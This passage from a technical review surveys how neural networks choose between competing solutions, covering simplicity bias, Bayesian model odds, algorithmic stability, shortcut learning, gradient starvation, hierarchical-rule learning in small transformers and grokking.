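The first phase of training explains this. When the starting weights are tiny, neurons turn much faster than they grow. Each neuron turns towards a direction set by the average of y·x over the examples that activate it. In a small training set, this average depends heavily on which examples activate the neuron, so neurons can settle in many different directions. If all inputs are at right angles to one another, the number of possible directions is of order 2ⁿ.

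With more data, the averages approach their expected values. In the problem that Boursier and Flammarion analyse, only two directions then remain, one for neurons with positive output weights and one for those with negative output weights. Even with thousands of neurons, the network behaves as if it had two. It therefore cannot fit the individual noisy points, and training ends in a local minimum, where no small change of the weights reduces the loss.

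Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks with 10,000 neurons on data with d = 5, without the proof's more artificial assumptions. The networks fitted every point in small training sets but stopped doing so at about 3,000 examples. The share of neurons closely aligned with the least-squares direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9, ignoring sign) rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000. For d = 5, d³·log d is only about 200, so the theorem is a guide to how the threshold grows with d, not to its value.

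Failing to fit the training set is an advantage here. Above the threshold, the test error beyond the unavoidable noise falls roughly as d/n, whereas a network that fits the noise can have excess error that does not approach zero as n grows.

The theorem applies only when n is large enough, and the evidence that these networks fit every point in smaller sets comes from the experiments. It also assumes that no input is nearly at right angles to β, which Boursier and Flammarion themselves call quite restrictive. They saw similar behaviour with a more complex target function, with a smooth activation function and with the Adam optimiser. Qiao and colleagues had earlier proposed that large training steps destabilise solutions that fit every point. Step size can't be the only cause, because the networks still failed to fit every point when the steps were very small. Which mechanism operates in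 larger models remains an open question.

Boursier and Flammarion call this "simplicity bias", a term that does not require a perfect fit. It is not implicit bias in the sense defined earlier, because training stops at a solution with a higher loss than others the network could represent.

### Bayesian odds between two solutions

A third kind of threshold depends on how much of the space of possible weights each solution occupies. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the weights and gives more probability to weights that predict the data well, which produces the posterior distribution. The posterior probability of a solution is the total probability of the weights in a small region around it.

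Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use an approximation from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It gives the logarithm of the odds of solution A against solution B:

log odds = n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n.

Here L is a solution's average loss on the training set, in nats. The loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. λ is the local learning coefficient. The approximation leaves out terms of order log log n.

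The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of weights with loss within ε of a solution's loss shrinks as ε gets smaller. This volume is proportional to ε^λ, sometimes with a logarithmic correction, so halving ε divides it by about 2^λ. In a classical model with a single best setting of d weights, λ is d/2. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

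Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is within ε of its minimum when |w| is at most √ε, so λ is 1/2. If we write w = u³, as in the depth-three diagonal network, the loss becomes u⁶. Then |u| can be as large as ε^(1/6), so λ is 1/6. If the best w is not zero, the loss is roughly quadratic around the best u, and λ is 1/2 again. So when the data determine each weight separately, a feature the network leaves unused adds less complexity than one it uses.

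Suppose two solutions have coefficients of 50 and 60 and fit 100,000 examples equally well. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the simpler solution has an advantage of about 10 × 11.5 = 115 nats, or odds of 10⁵⁰ to 1. About 23 examples would cancel this advantage if the simpler solution's loss on each were 5 nats higher than the other's. With a difference of 5 nats, the simpler solution gives the right answer a probability below 1% when the other gives it nearly 100%.

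With 22 such examples, the odds are about 170 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution, but with 24 they are about 130 to 1 against it. A difference of two examples in 100,000 is enough to reverse the odds if both coefficients stay the same. In reality, changing the data can also change the coefficients, and the omitted terms could shift the crossing point by an example or more.

Collecting more data of the same kind can also reverse the odds. Suppose one example in 10,000 contradicts the simpler solution, and each such example again adds 5 nats to that solution's loss. A dataset of 100,000 examples contains ten of these, which add 50 nats, and the simpler solution remains ahead. A dataset of a million contains 100, which add 500 nats, while the advantage from simplicity has grown only to 138 nats. The two terms balance at about 250,000 examples. This threshold is related to the critical dataset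 size that experimenters estimate for memorising and generalising solutions.

All of this describes the posterior. Applying it to a trained network requires assuming that stochastic gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet say that this is a hypothesis, not a theorem. They cite some theoretical and empirical support for it and regard the success of their own experiments as further evidence.

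The two-feature example shows that the assumption can fail. At depth three, its solutions form the curve a·u₁³ + b·u₂³ = 1, and a calculation gives λ = 1/2 at every point on it. The formula therefore gives neither feature an advantage that grows with n. Yet gradient descent from small starting weights puts nearly all the weight on one feature, and the starting weights partly determine which. The formula includes neither the starting weights nor the path of training, so it is safer to treat it as a prediction to test in each case than as a description of what training does.

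### Uniform stability

Stability theorems set a limit on how much a small change in the data can alter the result of training. Let A(S) be the weights that a training method produces from the training set S, and f(w; z) the loss of weights w on an example z. The method is ε-uniformly stable if

E[f(A(S); z)] − E[f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

for every possible example z and every two training sets S and S′ of n examples that differ in at most one example. E stands for the average over the method's random choices, which in practice means the average over seeds. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, show that the average gap between the training loss and the loss on new examples from the same distribution is then at most ε.

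Stochastic gradient descent is provably stable under certain conditions. Two runs with the same seed, one on training set S and one on S′, are identical until they reach the one example that differs. If each step uses a single example, the chance of drawing that one at any step is 1/n, where n is the number of examples in each set. Drawing it moves the two sets of weights apart by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L is the steepest slope of the loss. At every other step both runs use the same example, and stability depends on whether these shared steps drive the weights further apart.

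If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and the steps are small enough, they don't. Adding up the contributions gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n)·Σα,

where the sum runs over all training steps. With a constant step size, Σα/n is the step size times the number of passes through the data. Ten passes with α = 0.01 and L = 1 give a bound of 0.2, however large n is. To make the bound shrink as n grows, one has to take smaller steps or fewer passes.

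The guarantee is much better if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction. An L2 penalty on the weights has this effect. Steps where both runs use the same example then bring the two runs closer together, and the bound is 2L²/(γn) no matter how long training lasts.

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex. A shared step can then multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αβ, where β limits how quickly the slope changes. With αβ = 0.01, a thousand steps allow the distance to grow by a factor of about 21,000. Hardt and colleagues keep this growth under control by requiring the step size to shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t counts the steps and c is a constant. After T steps the bound is then of order

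T^(1 − 1/(βc+1))/n.

This severely restricts the kind of training that produces switches. The depth-three network in the two-feature example, starting from 0.001, needed an accumulated error of about 330. The error is never more than 1, so the step sizes must add up to at least 330. With steps of size 1/t, this takes about 10¹⁴³ steps. A larger c speeds up training, but the bound then approaches T/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, that bound gives no information once training has made a full pass through the data.

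Researchers are still extending these guarantees to other training methods. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers momentum, a common variant in which each step carries over part of the previous one.

### Why sparse methods cannot be uniformly stable

However, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that no sparse learning algorithm can be uniformly stable. Their main example is the Lasso, which fits a linear predictor by minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty. Replacing the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty makes the method stable but no longer sparse.

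A small calculation shows how the two penalties differ. Of 1,000 training examples, 999 have input (1, 1) and one has input (1, 0). The right answer is 1 for all of them. Both methods minimise the average squared error plus 0.1 times a penalty, which is |w₁| + |w₂| for the Lasso and w₁² + w₂² for the L2 method. We then replace the input (1, 0) with (0, 1).

| Method | Weights before | Weights after | Loss on (1, 0) before | Loss on (1, 0) after |
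| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty (Lasso) | (0.95, 0) | (0, 0.95) | 0.0025 | 1 |
| L2 penalty | (0.479, 0.474) | (0.474, 0.479) | 0.272 | 0.277 |

With a million examples instead of a thousand, replacing one changes each L2 weight by only about 0.000005, but the Lasso still moves all its weight from one feature to the other. The Lasso's ε therefore cannot shrink as the training set grows.

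This does not contradict the results of Hardt and colleagues, because the Lasso does not meet their conditions. In the example, neither the L1 penalty nor 999 of the 1,000 training inputs favours either feature, so the one remaining example determines the choice. An L2 penalty favours an even split, so a single example can only shift the weights slightly. The weaker guarantee for convex losses does not apply to the Lasso either, because it requires a loss without kinks and the L1 norm has a kink at zero. That guarantee also covers a limited number of gradient steps rather than the exact minimum.

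The instability comes from choosing the features, not from fitting their weights. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) relies on this distinction to analyse methods that use at most k features. It first analyses the stability of fitting with the set of features held fixed, then accounts for the choice among all possible sets of k features.

The theorem on sparse methods is at best suggestive for neural networks. After a finite amount of training, the solutions of deep diagonal networks are only nearly sparse, and the theorem doesn't establish how narrow the range of data is over which they shift from one solution to another. Fully connected linear networks don't have this source of instability because they are biased towards small L2 norms.

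This kind of instability need not harm predictions, either. Both Lasso solutions in the example predict 0.95 for the input (1, 1), which makes up nearly all of the data. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves, without relying on stability, that as the training set grows, the Lasso's average error on new data approaches the lowest any linear predictor can achieve. This holds if the data are bounded and the penalty shrinks slowly enough.

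### Why a bound on the loss does not protect the rule

Uniform stability limits changes in the loss, but two different rules can have the same loss. Suppose both nouns agree with the verb in every possible example z. AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT then have the same loss on every z. A method could switch rules whenever a single training sentence changed and still be uniformly stable with ε = 0.

If the set of possible examples were extended to include sentences like the one with the yaks, a small ε would rule out a switch from nearly all seeds learning one rule to nearly all seeds learning the other. But the definition compares averages over seeds. If half the seeds learn each rule both before and after the change in training data, the averages match even if every individual run has switched rules. The proofs of Hardt and colleagues are stricter than the definition because they compare two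 runs with the same seed.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as more examples change. Replacing k examples amounts to k single replacements in a row, so the loss can change by up to k·ε. With L = 1, γ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the strongly convex bound is 0.004 per replaced example. Shifting the mixture by one percentage point replaces 500 examples and raises the bound to 2, which does not restrict a loss between 0 and 1.

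Conversely, a method can be unstable even when the rule it learns stays the same. The memorising network of Cao and colleagues has a very small training loss and a large test loss, so by the theorem of Hardt and colleagues its ε can't be small. If an example is removed and the network is retrained, it goes from labelling that example correctly to guessing, but it still memorises its training set.

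## Experiments that vary the strength of a feature

The models in the last two sections are simple enough to solve. To find out whether larger networks also switch from one feature to another, experimenters build datasets in which each of two features predicts the label. They vary the strength of one feature and test the trained networks on inputs where the two features predict different labels. The core feature is the one the network is supposed to use, and the shortcut is easier but usually less reliable. In photographs of birds, for example, the bird is the core feature and the background of land or water is a shortcut.

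### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two meanings of "strength". A feature's predictivity is the probability that it indicates the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Their artificial datasets set the two independently. Each example has a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s, drawn from bell curves centred at +μ_c and +μ_s for one label and at −μ_c and −μ_s for the other. A larger μ makes the sign of the value match the label more often, which is the feature's predictivity. The network receives 100 numbers,

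x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c,

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions. The ratio α_s/α_c sets how much more available the shortcut is. Passing a feature through random nonlinear layers also makes it less available.

Hermann and colleagues score a network's relative reliance on two features from −1 (core feature only) to +1 (shortcut only). They define "shortcut bias" as this score minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. They kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's between 0.5 and 0.9, with shortcut-to-core availability ratios of up to 64. When both features were equally predictive, an eight-layer ReLU network preferred the more available one. With a large enough ratio, it was biased towards the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

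A network can have a positive bias without mostly using the shortcut. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.67, by direct calculation. A network with a bias of 0.53, the value for one network shown in the paper, would then have a reliance of −0.14, close to an even split.

Linear networks showed little bias, which makes sense because implicit bias can have little effect on a linear predictor trained on 3,200 noisy examples. For linear regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes exactly how reliance on a spurious feature depends on regularisation and on that feature's simplicity and correlation with the core feature.

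The published results are averages over ten runs, so they do not show whether individual networks jumped from one feature to the other. The accompanying theory suggests a gradual change. In an approximation for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, the difference in sensitivity to the two features varies smoothly and passes through zero where α_s·μ_s = α_c·μ_c. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the other feature 0.9, the shortcut would need about 24% more amplification for the network to be equally sensitive to both. However, this approximation applies to the kernel regime, where sharp selection is not expected anyway.

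One way to make a feature more available in an image is to make it larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle one to five times as large as the square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle's relative size increased. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even if its colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. They also trained the network on bird photographs in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the birds larger or removing patches of background reduced the effect.

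Predictivity and availability are harder to separate when the experimenter does not control both. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in trained models and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label. Varying only this correlation may therefore change both predictivity and availability.

### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

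An earlier study, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), found a much more extreme preference. It defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples using that feature alone. A linear feature, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four.

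The basic test dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features. Each of the 50 features predicts the label perfectly. Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples shows whether a trained network uses that feature. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once had essentially no effect, even in a larger version of the dataset with 249 of them. The same networks learned the slab features perfectly when the linear feature was removed from the training data.

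The same pattern appeared in images made by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class paired a zero with a car, and images in the other paired a one with a truck. Four large image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple, linear feature less predictive. In 10% of examples they replaced its value with one that carried no information, so that the feature alone could give at most 95% accuracy, while 7-slab features still gave 100%. Six network designs reached test accuracies of 94.0% to 94.9%, and shuffling the linear feature again reduced accuracy to chance. The networks' training accuracy was at least 98.4%, so they must have fitted many of the examples with an uninformative linear feature in a way that did not carry over to new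 data.

These experiments show all-or-nothing reliance at two noise levels, 0% and 10%, but they don't show where networks change from relying on the linear feature to relying on the slabs. At 100% noise the linear feature is useless, so the networks would presumably learn the slabs, as they did when the linear feature was absent. The change should therefore happen somewhere between 10% and 100%, but that range is far too wide to show whether it is sudden or gradual.

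### Gradient starvation

Part of the explanation for this neglect is that learning one feature weakens the training signal for the others. In the two-feature regression example, this happened through the shared error. In classification it works as follows:

1. Let m be the network's output on an example, counted as positive if the predicted label is right. The logistic loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−m)).
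2. The example's pull on the weights is proportional to the slope of this loss, which has size 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training m is near 0, so this factor is about 0.5.
3. The easy feature grows first and raises m on every example it classifies correctly. When m reaches 5, the factor is only 0.0067.
4. The same factor multiplies the gradient for every other feature in the example. A second feature now receives about 75 times less gradient than at the start, although it predicts the label as well as before.

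The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which studied how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it formally by saying that feature i starves feature j if increasing the strength of i reduces the trained network's response to j. They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one in a linearised network with weight decay and two slightly coupled features. This definition concerns the slope of a response curve, so starvation can be entirely gradual.

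In the best-known example from Pezeshki and colleagues, the change looks more abrupt. Two crescent-shaped groups of points interlock, so a network has to use both coordinates to separate them. The researchers moved the points slightly, until a straight line could separate the groups with a margin of 0.1. A two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary before the shift, but afterwards it relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary. The experiment shows that a small shift can have a large effect. However, it compares only two arrangements of the points, and the published boundaries are averages over ten runs, so it does not show how abruptly the boundary changes in between.

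Changing the loss gives better evidence for the mechanism. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training examples, while deliberate label noise limited the accuracy achievable from shape to 75%. At test time the colours were mostly reversed, and a network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7%. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident from colour alone. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network still learned colour, but it also learned enough about shape to outweigh it. However, they used the test environment to tune every method they compared.

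LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. The core feature is the XOR of two inputs, and the shortcut is a single input that correlates with the label. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and then learns XOR more slowly because it already has a large margin on examples that follow the shortcut. When the correlation is as strong as possible, the shortcut dominates even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. At a constant correlation strength, preliminary evidence suggests that the network can eventually learn XOR without forgetting the shortcut.

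### Examples that contradict the shortcut

Starvation is less severe if the shortcut is sometimes wrong, because the examples it gets wrong continue to produce gradients of nearly the maximum size. At an output of size 5, the gradient from a wrongly classified example is about 148 times as large as the gradient from a correctly classified one.

A simple case shows how much this helps the core feature. Suppose the core feature is always right, the shortcut is wrong on a share p of the examples, and the network has so far learned only the shortcut. The shortcut stops growing once the examples where it is right and those where it is wrong pull equally hard in opposite directions. By then, the average pull towards the core feature has dropped from 0.5 to 2p(1 − p). That is 19% of its initial value if the shortcut is wrong on 5% of examples, 4% if it is wrong on 1%, and 0.4% if it is wrong on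 0.1%. How fast the network learns the core feature therefore changes smoothly with p, but a change of one percentage point matters far more when the shortcut is almost always right.

A tiny change in the composition of a large dataset can still change the final solution abruptly. Suppose a linear classifier can use a shortcut that is twice as strong as the core feature and always correct on the training data. The maximum-margin solution puts twice as much weight on the shortcut and follows it when the two features disagree. Adding a single example that contradicts the shortcut changes the maximum-margin solution to one that uses only the core feature. But one example contributes only a tiny part of the total gradient, so a training run of realistic length may end long before the classifier reaches that solution.

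Small groups of conflicting examples also occur in ordinary image collections. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) recorded the loss on every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found the images whose loss changed most in a single training step. These images tended to form pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but needed opposite responses to it. For example, one group showed planes against a blue sky, and its counterpart showed other objects against a blue sky.

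A network that has not yet learned the shape of a plane can quickly reduce its loss by connecting sky with "plane". As training continues, it becomes more sensitive to this connection, and a normal gradient step starts to overshoot. One step strengthens the connection, which lowers the loss on planes and raises it on other objects with sky behind them. Those objects then have the larger gradient, so the next step weakens the connection too much. These swings grow until they appear as spikes in the overall loss.

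The oscillation can make the network rely less on the easy feature. In one comparison, the network's internal response to sky slowly shrank once ordinary gradient descent began to oscillate. With a very small step size, training did not oscillate, and the response to opposing features kept growing. The step size therefore affects how much the network relies on an easy feature, even when the data are identical. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, where large updates reset a neuron's growing use of colour. It tentatively attributes these updates to examples in which colour and label conflict.

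Rosenfeld and Risteski had to sort the groups by eye, and they don't claim a complete explanation. Their evidence is about the course of training, during which the response to sky rises, swings and then declines gradually. One could test whether these groups determine the final solution by removing one, retraining with many seeds and comparing the results.

### Where networks leave the easy feature

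Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict the changeover point. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length for a rule is

L + N·c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples and c the average number of bits needed to record a label once the rule is known. A shortcut has a small L but a large c. The core feature gives the shorter description when N exceeds

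N* = (L_core − L_shortcut)/(c_shortcut − c_core).

This resembles the Bayesian trade-off between complexity and loss, except that the penalty for complexity doesn't grow with log N. Suppose the core feature is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The preference then switches from the shortcut to the core feature at about 1,200 examples if the shortcut is right 75% of the time, 2,100 at 90%, 12,400 at 99% and 88,000 at 99.9%. With 50,000 examples, improving the shortcut from 99% to 99.9% would switch the preference from the core feature to the shortcut.

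Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, using a network with two hidden layers. They estimated L by adding up the excess loss while a network learned each feature separately, so a feature that takes more examples to learn counts as more complex. They then trained new networks on datasets of increasing size and recorded the size at which shuffling the digit shapes began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the colours did. As predicted, networks switched from colour to shape at smaller dataset sizes when colour was less reliable. Across all configurations tested, the predicted and observed changeover points had a correlation of 0.976.

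More data did not always increase reliance on the core feature. In a second set-up, digit shape gave at most 85% accuracy, while a watermark in the last column of pixels showed which of two colour codes applied. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark when they had enough examples to memorise its many patterns.

The theory predicts a sudden change at N*, but the measured reliance shifted gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that networks near the changeover use both features. This is plausible, but their curves average ten runs for datasets of up to 500 examples and only three for larger ones, so they do not establish whether individual networks use both.

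*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the dataset, CIFAR-10, fixed and varies how strongly a shortcut correlates with the label. It reports the networks' accuracy on clean images.

| Correlation of shortcut with label | Accuracy on clean images |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

Accuracy drops by 3.4 points as the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but by 48.3 points, to chance level for ten classes, as it rises from 0.95 to 1.0. Four correlation values are too few to tell whether the last drop is abrupt or steep but continuous.

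At 0.95, though, the standard deviation across four seeds was 2.3 points, which gives some evidence about individual runs. If three networks had been at 75% and one at 10%, the mean would have been nearly the same, but the standard deviation would have been around 30 points. So the individual networks were at an intermediate level, and the change up to that point looks gradual.

An experiment can also test a range of correlations that doesn't include the point where the network switches from relying on one feature to relying on the other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ResNet-18 on the foreground alone and on the shortcut alone. When the shortcut was a patch in the image, the patch dominated the foreground at every correlation strength tested, and more strongly at higher ones.

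The training method also matters. At a correlation of 0.95, *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* compared seven strengths of weight decay. With weak decay, the weights kept growing, which the paper interprets as continued reliance on the shortcut. With intermediate decay, they grew and then shrank, and accuracy on clean images peaked at about 58%. Strong decay suppressed learning in general.

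## Experiments that vary the mixture, diversity and size of the training set

Experimenters can change the proportions of different kinds of example in the training data, the variety among the examples, or their number, all without changing the strength of any feature. The experiments below mostly use small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their tasks are artificial, so the experimenters can write down the candidate solutions beforehand. A solution is a rule in the grammar tasks, an internal mechanism in the arithmetic tasks, and an input-output function in the regression tasks.

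### Two grammar tasks

Qin and colleagues trained networks on two tasks. In one, tense inflection, the network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. It can learn either AGREE-SUBJECT, a hierarchical rule that depends on the structure of the sentence, or AGREE-RECENT, a linear rule that depends only on the order of the words.

In question formation, the network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both turn *my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait* into the same correct question. They differ on *my unicorn who doesn't sing does move*. Here the hierarchical rule gives *does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?* and the linear rule gives *doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?*

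In both tasks the training sentences fit either rule. On the out-of-distribution test, the hierarchical rule again scores 100% and the linear rule 0%.

The data differ in how many sentences are centre-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main clause, as in *the keys that unlock the cabinet are here*. In a right-branching sentence, the extra material doesn't interrupt the main clause. None of the training questions are centre-embedded, because such questions would reveal the hierarchical rule. The network sees centre-embedded sentences only in a second task, copying statements unchanged.

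Qin and colleagues trained each network for 300,000 steps and used the same 50 seeds for each training set. All the networks reached 100% on the in-distribution test, but their out-of-distribution results depended on the copied statements in the training set. When the training set had no copied statements, or only right-branching ones, none of the networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

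This is probably because these networks learn by predicting every next word, including the words of the copied statements. In a right-branching sentence, nearby words are usually enough to predict the verb. But in *the keys that the bear uses are on the table*, the network has to connect *are* with *keys* across another noun and verb. A network that has learned to do this for statements apparently uses the same ability when it forms questions, although no training question requires it.

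For tense inflection, the researchers varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%, keeping the total number fixed. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and around chance on centre-embedded ones. By 50%, most seeds succeeded on both types.

Leaving out the copied statements removes half of the training set, and swapping one type of statement for the other replaces half of it, so none of these comparisons involves a small change in the data.

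### Steps of one percentage point

Five training mixtures for question formation differed by smaller steps. Each contained the same 50,000 questions, plus 50,000 statements to copy, with different shares of right-branching and centre-embedded statements. Two of the steps were only one percentage point of the statements, or 500 of the 100,000 training examples.

The first of these steps replaced 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones, and the median out-of-distribution accuracy fell sharply. This is good evidence that a small change in composition matters, but the median exaggerates the change when results fall into two clusters. For example, if the share of seeds scoring near 100% falls from 55% to 45% and the rest score near 0%, the median drops from near 100% to near 0%, even though that share fell by only 10 percentage points. The share of seeds that learn each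 rule is a better measure of how abrupt the change is.

The second small step was from 99% to 100% right-branching statements. At 99%, the networks consistently scored 0%, so they had learned the linear rule. At 100%, accuracy rose to about 25%, roughly what random guessing would give, so those networks had learned neither rule. The 500 centre-embedded statements lost in this step favoured the hierarchical rule, but they also supplied much of the variety in the set, because right-branching sentences have little structural variety. Losing them changed only 1% of the statements but probably greatly reduced the number of distinct sentence structures.

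### Stable runs and oscillating runs

Many networks did not settle on either rule. Their accuracy on the in-distribution test stayed at 100% while their out-of-distribution accuracy swung up and down. To measure these swings, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and computed its total variation,

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where Acc_t is the out-of-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. TV is simply the average change from one checkpoint to the next. Over 150 checkpoints, a run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a TV of about 0.007. A run whose accuracy moves by 30 percentage points every time has a TV of 0.3.

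In all five mixtures, the stable runs, meaning those with low total variation, ended at either 0% or 100%. When one type of statement dominated, nearly all the stable runs followed the corresponding rule. In more mixed data, for instance with 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%. Both groups had the same data and training procedure, so the seed determined which rule a stable run learned. The less stable a run was, the less consistently the network applied either rule at the end. The results for tense inflection were similar.

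The two clusters are clear only when the unstable runs are excluded, so the exclusion itself may create them. Accuracy near 0% or 100% may fluctuate less because it can move in only one direction. This can't fully explain the clusters, because networks that memorise sentence structures can be stable at intermediate accuracies.

The measured outcome of an unstable run also depends on the step at which training stops. On the original training data, every run first dropped to 0% accuracy out of distribution, around when the training loss stopped falling. Some runs later began to follow the hierarchical rule, often with large swings in accuracy. Someone who compares two networks at a single checkpoint could therefore mistake a swing within one run for an effect of the data.

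### How many sentence structures are enough

Qin and colleagues also varied diversity, which they defined as the number of distinct syntax trees in the copied statements. Two sentences have the same tree if swapping words alone can turn one into the other, as with *my unicorn loves her rabbit* and *your zebra eats some apples*. They kept the number of statements at 50,000, all centre-embedded. For each level of diversity, they trained models with 50 random seeds and recorded the share that had committed to a rule, meaning that their accuracy was above 95% or below 5%.

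| Distinct syntax trees | Behaviour during training | What the networks learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | They memorise particular structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Many do not commit to a rule |
| At least 50 | Stable | They commit to the hierarchical rule |

The memorising networks apply the hierarchical rule only to familiar structures. When the copied statements all had the same tree, a network applied the rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one, but its accuracy fell to chance (25%) on very different trees. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a test sentence was to the training sentences, which suggests that the network had begun to extend the rule to new structures.

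The networks also needed diverse data to learn the linear rule. The researchers used 99% right-branching statements and varied the number of different trees among the remaining 1%. With few trees the networks memorised, with an intermediate number they became unstable, and with many they settled on the linear rule. The networks therefore learned a general rule only when the data was diverse enough, and which rule they learned depended on the data's composition.

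These changes in diversity are much larger than the one-point steps in composition. Going from 5 to 50 trees is a tenfold increase, and the networks pass through a broad unstable range rather than switching at a single number of trees. Qin and colleagues caution that results from such controlled settings may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks at once.

### Why memorising becomes more expensive

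More data can favour a general solution even when the extra examples add no new structure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of this. In grokking, a network reaches perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy is still poor, and its test accuracy becomes perfect only after much more training.

Varma and colleagues explain this as a competition between two kinds of circuit, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. A memorising circuit stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit computes them. Both can fit the whole training set.

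A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Even after the network gets every training answer right, larger logits reduce the loss by making it more confident. But larger logits generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The total of the loss and this penalty is therefore lower when the network uses the circuit that produces the largest logits for a given size of weights. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient.

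Efficiency depends on the number of training examples as follows:

1. Add one example to the training set. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer, so it needs no change and no larger weights.
2. A memorising circuit probably gives the wrong answer. It has to store the new example, which takes extra weight.
3. The cost of memorising therefore rises with every example, while the cost of generalising stays the same.
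4. For a handful of examples, memorising is cheaper. At some larger number the costs are equal, and this is the critical dataset size.

The trade-off resembles the Bayesian odds between a simple and a complex solution, but with the size of the weights in place of complexity.

Varma and colleagues tested the argument with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and these networks needed larger weights to produce a given logit as the number of examples grew. In networks that relied almost entirely on the known generalising algorithm, the size of the weights needed did not depend on the number of examples. Both results agree with the theory. However, efficiency varied considerably between seeds, so two networks trained on the same number of examples can have different critical sizes.

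### A switch or a mixture

The efficiency argument doesn't determine what happens at the critical size. A network could use one circuit alone or a blend of both. Varma and colleagues examine this with a simple model in which the circuits give identical outputs on the training set. Circuit i contributes with strength wᵢ and adds a weight-decay penalty proportional to

Pᵢ²·wᵢ^(2/κ),

where Pᵢ is the size of its weights at strength 1. The number κ measures how quickly the output grows with the weights: multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. In a ReLU network without biases, κ is the number of layers.

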